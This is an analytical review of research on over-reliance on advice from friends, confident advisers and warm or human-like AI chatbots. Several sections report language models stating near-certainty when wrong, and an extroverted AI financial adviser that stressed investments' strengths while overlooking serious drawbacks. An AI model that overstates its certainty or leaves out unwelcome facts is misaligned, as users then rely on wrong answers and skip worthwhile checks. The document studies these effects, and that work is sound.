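Couples who felt they barely knew each other may have split up early, which would skew a comparison of new and established couples. Swann and Gill therefore also followed 40 students who were sharing rooms with people they hadn't known before. Over the first six weeks, the students' average confidence in their predictions about their roommates rose from 63% to 70%. The correlation between predicted and actual answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47. That rise could be due to chance, though a study this small could also miss a modest improvement. Students who had grown closer to their roommates were much more confident than the others (correlations of 0.46 to 0.63) but no more accurate.

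Swann and Gill's explanation is that closeness gives people a richer mental picture of each other, with more details and more connections among those details. But some of the details only seem relevant to the question being judged. For example, someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may become more confident that the partner has had few sexual partners, although the facts are unrelated.

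In *On the Genesis of Confidence*, Gill, Swann and Silvera (1998) tested this explanation by controlling how much people learned about a stranger. Students watched a videotaped interview and then predicted the interviewee's answers about sexual history and personal qualities. Everyone watched for the same length of time, but for some students the sound was off while the interviewee responded to 15 statements about attitudes and behaviour. Some students also knew in advance which qualities they would be judging, which helped them organise what they heard. Those who heard everything and knew what to listen for were more confident than the rest, but no more accurate.

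In a second experiment, students with richer impressions answered faster and found it easier to answer. When Gill and colleagues controlled for this ease, richness no longer predicted confidence. People apparently treat an answer that comes to mind easily as more likely to be right. In a later experiment, people's impressions became richer when they received relevant information or information that only seemed relevant, but not when the information was obviously irrelevant. A man's fondness for mystery films, for example, may seem relevant to his intelligence.

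The statements discussed in the videotaped interviews included the saying that there is no place like home. Unsurprisingly, knowing an interviewee's opinion of it did not help students guess that person's sexual history. The experiments show that information can raise confidence without raising accuracy, but they do not show that most of what friends learn about each other is useless.

The same process could affect advice. A man deciding whether to follow his sister's suggestion about a drug may know that she is careful with money, reads widely and never misses an appointment. These facts make it easy to think of her as reliable, but they do not show how often she is right about drugs. Neither paper measured how much weight people gave to advice from someone close to them, so the effect on advice is an inference.

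Long acquaintance can also inflate the adviser's confidence. Swann and Gill cite two studies from the 1960s in which clinicians grew steadily more confident in their impressions of clients while the accuracy of those impressions stayed low. A doctor or financial adviser who has known a client for years may therefore sound surer than their knowledge of the client justifies. In the experiment with expert advisers, the adviser's confidence best predicted whether the judge followed the advice. It is harder to say whether long-standing clients over-rely on such advisers, because Kämmer and colleagues left applied research on financial, legal and medical advice out of their review, and long relationships between advisers and clients are common in those fields.

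Feeling that they know someone may also make it harder for people to notice that person's lies. Swann and Gill cite a 1995 study suggesting that people cannot tell when others are lying about their sexual history. They warn that someone could grow more and more confident in a partner who keeps lying. However, people are also poor at detecting lies outside close relationships, and the citation does not establish that closeness makes them worse at it.

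### Believing that a friend knows you

People can also overestimate how well a friend understands them. This matters for personal advice, such as which job to take, because the value of that advice depends partly on how well the adviser knows the person asking.

Gershoff and Johar (2006), in *Do You Know Me?*, studied 109 pairs of friends. One friend in each pair rated 40 film categories on a seven-point scale and estimated how many of these ratings the other would guess correctly. The other friend then guessed the ratings. Gershoff and Johar measured closeness by asking how much time the friends spent together, how much they talked, how much they shared their worries and how much they liked each other. They then split the pairs into two halves.

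| | Less close friends | Closer friends |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of exact matches | 58% | 70% |
| Actual share of exact matches | 21% | 23% |
| Estimated matches among five favourite categories | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Actual matches among five favourite categories | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Requiring an exact match on a seven-point scale is a strict test, and some people may have counted near misses as correct when they estimated their accuracy. That cannot easily explain the results for favourite categories, where answers were not on a scale. It also does not explain why closer friends expected to be much more accurate than less close friends but were barely more accurate.

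People also overestimated their friends' knowledge of US state capitals, expecting them to get 50% right when they got 25%, but they overestimated close friends no more than less close ones. Gershoff and Johar conclude that closeness does not make people think their friends are better at everything. People want to believe that close friends know them well, because being known is part of what makes a friendship close.

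If so, closeness should distort reliance most when people ask for advice about themselves, and less when they ask about facts. But PsyPost's *Why we can't accurately judge our friends' behavior* (2013) reports that people rate their friends' behaviour on a series of tasks more positively than strangers do, regardless of how well the friends perform. The auditors also trusted close colleagues too uncritically on a professional matter that had nothing to do with how well those colleagues knew them. Perhaps friendship raises people's opinion of someone's general ability and further closeness adds little, but these studies are too different to settle the point.

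Gershoff and Johar also connected beliefs about a friend's knowledge to reliance. They asked 113 students how likely they would be to let a friend choose a film for them at a video store. Students with closer friends were more willing, and their belief that the friend knew their tastes better statistically explained this. The students did not have to watch the film, so the measure is closer to an intention than to behaviour. Still, this result is the most direct link in these studies between an inflated belief about a friend and a decision to rely on that friend.

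In a third study, Gershoff and Johar asked each person in 44 pairs of friends to estimate how well the other knew their tastes in restaurants, groceries and leisure activities. Each person then received false feedback that the friend had done either better or worse than expected, and made a new estimate. For restaurants, people with closer friends raised their estimates by 50% of the maximum possible amount after positive feedback and lowered them by 35% of the maximum possible amount after negative feedback. The pattern was the same for groceries and leisure activities. People with less close friends responded about equally to positive and negative feedback.

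Taking good news about a friend more seriously than bad news suggests a wish to protect the friendship. Years of experience with a friend are a good reason to give little weight to one new result, but that reason applies equally to good and bad news. The asymmetry also means that an overestimate of a friend could survive a long run of mixed evidence, since each success counts for more than each failure.

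### When closeness earns extra weight

Giving friends more weight than strangers isn't necessarily a mistake. People usually give advice a weight of 0.39, when an adviser as accurate as they are deserves 0.50. A weight of 0.61 would be off by the same amount, so closeness could add up to 0.22 to the weight of an equally accurate friend's advice without leaving the judge worse off than at 0.39.

Friends also have knowledge that strangers lack. In a study by Swann and Gill, people's predictions of their partners' favourite activities correlated with the partners' answers at 0.57. When the answers were randomly matched with predictions made about someone else, the correlation was still 0.28, because many people enjoy the same things. An adviser who knows a person this much better than a stranger does may deserve considerably more weight on personal questions.

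Most of this advantage seems to come early in a relationship. At the start of term, the new roommates' predictions about activities already correlated with the answers at 0.44, compared with 0.19 for random pairs, and the predictions improved only slightly after that. In Gershoff and Johar's study, closer friends were hardly better informed than less close ones. On questions about the judge's own life, a casual friend may therefore deserve more weight than a stranger, but a best friend deserves little more than a casual one, even though people feel much surer of the best friend.

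All these tests asked for predictions across many situations. Swann and Gill point out that people may be better at predicting how a partner will behave around them, and that their confidence may be more justified in those situations. For example, a wife who cannot guess her husband's questionnaire answers may still be good at telling when he is exaggerating to her.

Friends also often have better motives than strangers. Kämmer and colleagues describe experiments in which advisers who could gain from giving bad advice gave more biased advice to several people, or to someone unidentified, than to one identified person. A friend nearly always advises an identified person, and will probably have to face that person if the advice turns out badly. These are better reasons to trust a friend's intentions than to trust their competence.

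Kindness can make advice less accurate. In another experiment in the same review, advisers supported a person's existing beliefs more strongly when they expected the person to be defensive. Friends are well placed to know when to expect this. Wagner and Zhang worry that a friend who knows what someone already thinks may agree to please them.

Friends who share the judge's information, or who adjust their advice towards the judge's opinion, tend to make the same errors as the judge. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and a stranger's errors have a standard deviation of 12 and are independent of the judge's. The stranger's advice then deserves a weight of 0.41 and can reduce the judge's error variance from 100 to 59. If a friend's errors have the same standard deviation as the stranger's but correlate with the judge's at 0.5, the friend's advice deserves a weight of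 only 0.32 and can reduce the variance only to 87. A more accurate friend, with a standard deviation of 11, would deserve about as much weight as the stranger but would still reduce the variance only to 82. Asking a friend can therefore be less useful than asking a stranger, even when the friend is more accurate and the judge weights both correctly.

Gershoff and Johar suggest that accepting a friend's recommendation may strengthen the friendship, much as accepting a gift does, and that this benefit may outweigh the harm of relying on the friend too much. Someone who watches a dull film because a friend chose it loses an evening but may please the friend. The argument is much weaker for surgery or a pension, where a mistake does more harm and a good friend would not want to be followed out of politeness.

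### What an AI adviser lacks

An AI adviser can create some of the conditions that make people too sure of their friends. A person who talks to a chatbot every day learns how it talks and may find it easy to imagine what it will say next. If that ease makes people more confident, as it did in the video experiments, they will feel that they know how reliable the chatbot is, whether or not they have checked its answers. A chatbot that mentions last week's job interview may also seem to know its user well. Users may protect that belief from bad news, as close friends do, if they value the relationship in the same way. Bowen Wan, who described ChatGPT as a friend, may have valued it that way, but many users probably don't.

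The chatbot lacks several of the features that justify giving extra weight to a human friend's advice. For example, it will not lose a friend if its advice causes harm. Its maker can face consequences, such as the lawsuit over Wan's death, but these give the company a reason to improve its product in general, without ensuring that any particular reply gets the care of a friend who will have to live with the result.

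A friend has usually also seen the user in situations the user would not think to describe. A sister may have noticed that her brother becomes confused when he skips a dose, while he may have told a chatbot only that he feels fine. Because a chatbot depends heavily on the user's account, its advice may repeat the user's mistakes. In the calculation above, the chatbot would then resemble the friend with correlated errors more than the independent stranger.

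Two other differences would make people less likely to follow a chatbot than a friend. In a review, Kämmer and colleagues report that people who repeatedly swapped the roles of judge and adviser gave each other's estimates more weight as the experiment went on, possibly out of reciprocity. Users seldom advise a chatbot in return. The review also describes people who followed biased advice because they feared that refusing would signal distrust. Users can ignore a chatbot without offending it, so they have less reason to follow advice that seems wrong.

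## Does a confident adviser get more weight than its accuracy earns?

In the experiment with expert advisers, the adviser's confidence was a better predictor than a prior relationship of whether judges would match the expert's answer. Sounding confident is also much easier than building a relationship, since a person or a chatbot can sound sure about anything. If judges respond to confidence, they will give some advisers more weight than their accuracy warrants, unless the advisers who sound sure are also right.

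### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser's probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser.

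*WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (Wake Forest University, 2001), an early account of the research, describes two advisers who had correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks. An adviser who gives a stock a 90% chance of rising and one who gives it 65% are both right if it rises. Yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser, and students tended to think that adviser knew more and had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

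Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is reasonable when the two go together. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, note that in many perceptual tasks, people are more often correct when they feel surer of their judgements. Confidence can therefore help a listener choose among one adviser's answers, but it helps less in choosing between advisers, because some people sound sure about everything. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, describe the relation between confidence and accuracy as weak to nonexistent, and add that people rely on confidence even when advisers inflate it on purpose.

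A false impression of precision can be as harmful as fondness for an adviser. If confident wording makes a poor adviser's errors seem smaller than they are, the person receiving the advice may rely on it so heavily that their judgment ends up less accurate than it would have been without it.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers in that research could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions.

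### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was sure of the mistaken claim. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript. Those whose witness was absolutely sure found the witness more credible than those whose witness was unsure, but this reversed when the transcript exposed an error. In the second, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident and at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about something else that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

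In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match. However, participants judged the credibility of fictional witnesses, which is closer to trust than to reliance.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied both an adviser's confidence and its accuracy in *Cheap talk and credibility*. Their 184 participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. Participants learned the true weight each time. They then judged five more photographs with advice but no confidence ratings or feedback.

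Participants rated the confident adviser who had been wrong at 2.23 out of 5 for credibility, lower than the 2.84 they gave the unconfident adviser who had been equally wrong. But the adviser's earlier confidence made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave the later advice. Earlier accuracy did make a difference. Advisers who had been right received a weight of 0.84, and those who had been wrong received 0.54. That is still considerable influence after five errors in a row, perhaps because participants believed that the adviser had seen a better picture.

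In a second study, Sah and colleagues varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. The 377 participants judged five photographs. Some received free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, some received none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. They could earn at most two tickets on each photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unconfident advisers |
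|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference could be chance) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, participants gave practically the same weight to advisers who were always right (0.77) and advisers who were always wrong (0.79), so they were relying on the adviser's confidence, not its accuracy. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the formula ignored direction, so it would have counted a move away from the advice as influence. Participants were also warier in their ratings than in their behaviour. They rated a confident, accurate adviser at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, but gave the advice a similar weight in both conditions.

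When people could buy feedback, those with a confident adviser bought it for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs, compared with 1.58 for those with an unconfident adviser. The adviser's confidence thus discouraged people from getting the feedback that could have shown it was unjustified. Chatbot users are often in a similar position, since checking takes effort and many answers are never tested. Someone who follows confident advice about a diet or a difficult colleague may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

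People who get no feedback can still partly judge an adviser by trusting it less when it disagrees with an answer they are sure of. Pescetelli and Yeung gave 46 people four virtual advisers who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched it. People could tell the advisers apart with or without feedback, as long as the advisers' errors were independent of their own. When judge and adviser make the same mistakes, this method fails because the adviser's agreement looks like evidence of accuracy. An AI that confidently repeats a user's own error would therefore seem accurate to that user.

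### Advisers who profit from sounding sure

If confidence attracts customers and errors often go unnoticed, advisers have a reason to exaggerate how sure they are. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which advisers sold their advice. Overconfidence helped them sell it, and competition made them more overconfident.

*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a press report on Moore's research reposted by Crossing Wall Street, describes a game in which buyers could see how confident each adviser was before they saw the advice. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers did learn to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. The trend toward more precise answers disappeared when each buyer could only take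 or leave a single adviser's advice.

Something similar may happen to language models without anyone intending it. Developers train these models partly on people's preferences between possible answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites a proposed explanation that this training makes models overconfident because people prefer answers that sound certain. The other suspected cause is the models' training text, which includes many online forum exchanges where the questions sound confident and the answers are often hedged.

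### What people infer from a model's wording

People rely much more on a language model's answer when its wording sounds confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people would rely on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase, but the differences are very large.

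*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of hedging, a pre-registered experiment with 404 participants. When the model prefaced answers with a first-person hedge, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately themselves, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers from it. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

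Most answers contain no hedge. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express confidence in words unless a prompt asks for it, and that people in earlier research relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. People apparently take a plain statement as a confident one, so they can give a chatbot's answer too much weight even when it doesn't express confidence.

Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one part of the study, they varied the stated certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") and the length of the explanation. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, an early model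 behind ChatGPT, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's judgements with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users normally never see. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, GPT-3.5's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time, where chance would be 50%. People who read the model's ordinary explanations judged the right answer more likely to be correct only 59% of the time. The gap was much the same for the two other models. The models' internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers to doubt, but that information was mostly missing from their explanations.

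To simulate a model that states its confidence accurately, the researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the internal confidence. People's estimates of the model's accuracy improved, but their own answers did not. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who have another source to turn to, and most participants lacked the knowledge to do better themselves. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

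In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions and could follow links or search the web. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second also saw an uncertainty score for each whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

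The score for the whole answer had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI. Highlighting individual words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the unmarked words looked reliable. Acceptance rose from about 83% to 89% for correct answers and from about 52% to 57% for wrong ones. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, these gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy stayed at about 65%.

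The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Sah and colleagues' participants checked less when an adviser sounded sure, but here a detailed display of the AI's uncertainty also reduced checking, possibly because people felt the display had done it for them.

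### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Hedges and scores can improve reliance only if they appear on the answers likely to be wrong. Rathi and colleagues tested this by prompting models to express their confidence when answering 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. When GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, expressed near-absolute certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time across the languages, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It got about 22% of all questions wrong, so its emphatic wording was a somewhat useful signal. Emphatic answers from two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were wrong 39% and 49% of the time, and were no more accurate than hedged ones.

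Users can also discount a model's hedging. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave them little protection against overreliance.

All of these models date from 2024. The best models of late 2026 answer far more such questions correctly, so a smaller share of their emphatic answers is probably wrong. But that would be true even if they sounded equally sure of every answer, and rarer errors are easier to miss. Villavicencio and colleagues still describe models' uncertainty estimates as often overconfident, though they too used an older model, GPT-4o mini. These experiments don't show how closely the newest models' wording follows their accuracy.

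### An adviser that always sounds 95% sure

Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions, is right 70% of the time and always sounds 95% sure. A listener has an opinion on each of 200 questions, with a 60% chance of being right on 100 hard ones and an 85% chance on 100 easier ones. The listener knows which questions are which. The adviser is equally accurate on both kinds, and its errors are independent of the listener's. When the two disagree, the listener should side with whichever is more likely to be right.

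| How the listener treats the adviser | Hard questions right | Easier questions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60 | 85 | 145 |
| Believes it is 95% reliable | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Knows it is 70% reliable | 70 | 85 | 155 |

A listener who takes the adviser's confidence at face value always defers, and gets five fewer answers right than with no adviser. A listener who knows the adviser's real accuracy gets ten more right than with no adviser. The overconfidence only causes errors on the easier questions, where the listener knew more than the adviser. It does no harm on the hard questions, because the adviser is right 70% of the time and the listener only 60%.

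The listener may also skip worthwhile checks. Suppose a mistake costs £100 and checking an answer costs £10. Someone who has no opinion of their own and believes the adviser is wrong 5% of the time expects to lose £5 by not checking, so they don't check. If the adviser is actually wrong 30% of the time, the expected loss is £30, and each unchecked answer costs on average £20 more than checking would have.

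Even a listener who has learned to read "95% sure" as "70% likely" can't tell which answers to doubt if the adviser sounds equally sure every time. Another adviser might also be right 70% of the time overall, but be 90% accurate on half of the questions and 50% accurate on the rest, and tell the listener which were which. If both halves contained equal numbers of hard and easier questions, the listener could get about 163 right.

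### Does familiarity correct for confidence?

None of these experiments varied both how well people knew an adviser and how confident it sounded. Li and Steyvers come closest with an experiment on practice in *Learning to Trust* (2026). They told 200 people that an AI was judging which colour had more moving dots. Both colours had the same number, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue to whether the experimenters would score its answer as right. People judged 50 of its answers and learned the result after each one.

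One group had an overconfident AI, whose confidence was typically around 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. In the first ten trials, the group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. In the last ten, it accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. The experiment took about nine minutes. People had more trouble with an AI that was more often right when its confidence was lower. In that group, 44% never learned to interpret the AI's confidence correctly, compared with under 15% in the others.

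Familiarity can therefore quickly reduce the influence of an adviser's confidence, but Li and Steyvers' participants had two advantages that chatbot users may lack. They learned immediately whether each answer was right, and the overconfident AI still sounded less sure when it was wrong.

Closeness without those advantages could strengthen the effect instead. The roommates in Swann and Gill's study became more confident in their judgements of each other without becoming much more accurate, and a user who feels sure of an AI may see even less reason to check a confident answer. This is an inference from separate experiments, and testing it would require giving people the same advice in both confident and hedged wording, from an AI they had used for weeks and from one that was new to them.

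## Does a warm or friendly manner make people follow wrong advice?

An adviser can easily sound warm or confident even when the advice is wrong. People often like warm advisers more and sometimes say they trust them more. There is much less evidence that warmth changes how often people follow advice, and almost none that it makes their decisions worse.

### Advisers who show trust in the judge

Some of the best evidence that friendly behaviour gives a human adviser more influence comes from Haran and Weisel, who varied what advisers did, not how they spoke. Participants first played a game with their future adviser, who had ten points and could transfer either all ten or just one to the participant. Transferred points tripled, and the participant could later send some back, so transferring all ten showed trust that the participant would return a fair share. The participant then made a series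 of estimates with advice from the same person. Participants knew that advisers earned money for accurate advice and gained nothing from having it followed.

In the first experiment, 184 people saw a grid for one second and judged which of two colours filled more of it. Their advisers had seen it for eight seconds. When the two disagreed, participants switched to the adviser's answer 62.5% of the time if the adviser had trusted them and 37.6% of the time if not (d = 0.65). In a second experiment, where participants made numerical estimates, the difference in the weight of advice was similar (d = 0.59).

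These advisers knew more than the judges, so extra weight was an improvement. To find out what happens with poor advisers, Haran and Weisel asked 404 people to estimate the average of 100 numbers after seeing ten of them. The ideal weight was 0.72 for advice from people who had seen twenty numbers and 0.31 for advice from people who had seen only five. People gave the well-informed advisers too little weight, but came closer to 0.72 if the adviser had trusted them. They gave the poorly informed advisers too much weight if the adviser had trusted them, and roughly the right weight if not. Being trusted had about the same effect in both cases (d = 0.66 and 0.63), so it increased reliance without making it better calibrated.

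People relied somewhat too much on trusting but poorly informed advisers. The test statistics imply that they gave these advisers an average weight of at most about 0.56. A judge who used that weight every time would still have done better than with no advice, because the break-even point was 0.62.

Haran and Weisel then tested whether being trusted makes people more open to advice from anyone. The effect was large for those of the 609 participants who were advised by the person they had played with (d = 0.76). It was smaller for those who had only watched their adviser trust or distrust someone else (d = 0.43). When one person trusted the participants and a different person advised them, the effect was smaller still and could have been due to chance (d = 0.19). People were therefore reacting mainly to the adviser's own behaviour.

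Part of that reaction was a higher opinion of the adviser's ability. Across three of the experiments, people thought trusting advisers had given accurate advice in about one more round out of eight than distrusting ones. Gratitude may also have contributed. In a workplace scenario, 202 employed people imagined a senior colleague who either let them lead an important presentation or gave it to someone else. Those he trusted to lead it felt more grateful and indebted to him, rated him as more competent, and said they were more likely to follow his advice on an unrelated hiring decision (d = 0.63). His perceived competence and a combined measure of gratitude and perceived goodwill each statistically explained part of this difference. In a repeat with 133 students, only the result for competence clearly replicated.

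All of these experiments compared trust with distrust and had no neutral group. Some of the difference may therefore come from people discounting an adviser who had snubbed them. Chatbots seldom snub their users, so making one friendlier may increase its influence by less than the difference measured in these experiments.

### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested directly whether a warm manner makes people accept an AI's mistakes. They gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered Asian elephants when the right answer was bottlenose dolphins.

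The researchers randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one gave the same answers, but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. Because the answers were the same, the experiment separates the effect of manner from the loss of accuracy that training a model to be warm can cause. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

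| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers | 0.72 | .030 |
| Agreement with its correct answers | 0.66 | .057 |
| Agreement with all its answers | 0.47 | .077 |
| Accuracy when it was wrong | −0.29 | .347 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.18 | .225 |

An effect of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds of agreeing. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. For correct answers, a 50% chance would rise to about 66%.

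Warmth had almost the same effect on people's reliance on wrong answers as on correct ones, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong ones. They suggest that people become uncertain when other sources contradict the chatbot, and that warmth then makes them more likely to accept its answer. But the two estimates differ by only 0.06, and each has a standard error of about a third. One falls just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other just outside it, which is no evidence that they differ. If warmth had any effect, it made people more likely to follow the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the estimate for all answers combined was not significant.

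A general pull toward the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, also explains why accuracy did not clearly fall. The chatbot was right half the time, so following it more often raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others. The four-option multiple-choice format further limited the harm to accuracy, because someone who would have chosen a different wrong answer did no worse by switching to the chatbot's.

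Confident advisers made people less likely to buy feedback in the experiment by Sah and colleagues, but warmth had no detectable effect on checking. Most participants seemed to follow a fixed habit, since 82 visited non-AI websites on all six questions and 63 never did. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven people mentioned its manner, four of them as a negative.

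The researchers adjusted their estimates for people's trust in chatbots and for how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, but people gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers. If warmth changed those ratings, the adjustment could have hidden or distorted part of warmth's effect.

### Friendlier AI advisers that gained no influence

*Personalized to Persuade*, a larger experiment by the same three researchers, found no sign that warmth increased reliance. The researchers asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve the risk budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. One version of the assistant was neutral, and the other was warm, praising people's questions and using emojis. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after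 the conversation, with no detectable difference between the warm and neutral versions.

The warm assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one unless it also referred to people's jobs or hobbies. Without those references, it lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven fewer points on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made it seem less competent, which would matter in a decision about flood risk. The question had no correct answer and the participants had nothing at stake, so the experiment measured how much the assistant influenced people, but not whether it led them into mistakes.

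In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people answered questions about income, reoffending and dating with help from a panel of three AIs. The AIs in some panels had human names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone.

| Task | Changed answer after disagreement, plain panel | Changed answer after disagreement, human-like panel |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
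| Dating | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences was significant. People were also about as likely to keep a correct first answer when a human-like panel gave wrong advice as when a plain panel did, and their accuracy did not change. However, each group had only about 30 people, and the results for the plain panels came from an earlier experiment. On the dating questions, people rated the human-like panel as more useful, even though it did not clearly influence them more.

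A much larger study suggests that the effect on trust may depend on the country. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed warmth and empathy, and asked social follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version, but no more intelligent or competent.

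Trust did not rise across all the countries, either in questionnaires or in a trust game with real money. Features that increased trust in one country could reduce it in another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat their comparisons between countries as exploratory, so the particular pattern may not be reliable. Entrusting money also differs from following advice, but the result is a reason not to assume that a friendly design increases trust everywhere.

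### A cheerful financial adviser

One experiment appears to show people preferring a friendly AI adviser that gave them worse guidance. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people for the two studies in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* The study of adviser personality produced usable data from 31 of them. Each participant played an investor with particular preferences, discussed four stocks with an AI adviser and ranked them, then repeated the exercise with a second adviser. The researchers instructed one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more reserved.

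The researchers compared each ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7) than the conscientious one (4.89). They rated the two advisers' knowledge about equally.

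The result for emotional trust, which means feeling content to rely on the adviser, is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across all participants, the ratings were 5.15 for the extroverted adviser and 5.04 for the conscientious one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was significant (5.24 against 4.71) only among participants whose preferences both advisers had mostly understood. This was one of fourteen comparisons of the two advisers' ratings, so a false positive among them would not be surprising.

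The extroverted adviser's guidance may not have been worse either. If people ranked four stocks at random, their correlations with the expert's ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. An average over 31 people would have a standard error of about 0.1, so two such averages could easily differ by 0.14 by chance. In addition, the participants all came from one university and had no money of their own at stake, and the advisers ran on a small model from 2024.

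Even if the difference in guidance is real, it may have had causes other than the adviser's friendly manner. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, and Takayanagi and colleagues found that it focused on the strengths of investments and overlooked serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account and used more negative and uncertain language, so participants received different information. Seven of them described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful and the other as less confident, so they may have been responding to confidence as much as to friendliness.

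These findings still point to a risk that Yazan and colleagues did not test, because they changed only the chatbot's manner and kept its facts the same. A developer who instructs a model to be cheerful may also change which facts it mentions. Users could then make worse decisions because the chatbot left out bad news, even if they relied on it no more than on a sober one.

### Where liking, trust, reliance and accuracy part company

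Few experiments have measured every step from liking an adviser to making a worse decision, and the results differ from one step to the next.

| Study | Change in the adviser | Opinion of the adviser | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haran and Weisel | Showed trust instead of distrust | Usually seemed more accurate | Rose | Weights nearer the ideal for good advice, further from it for poor advice |
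| Yazan and colleagues | Warm wording | Seemed warmer | Rose for wrong answers, uncertain overall | No clear change |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Praise and emojis | No clear change in trust | No clear change | No correct answer |
| *More Isn't Always Better* | Faces, names and conversational tone | More useful on one task | No clear change | No clear change |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Extroverted instead of conscientious | More willing to use it | Not measured separately | Lower, possibly by chance |

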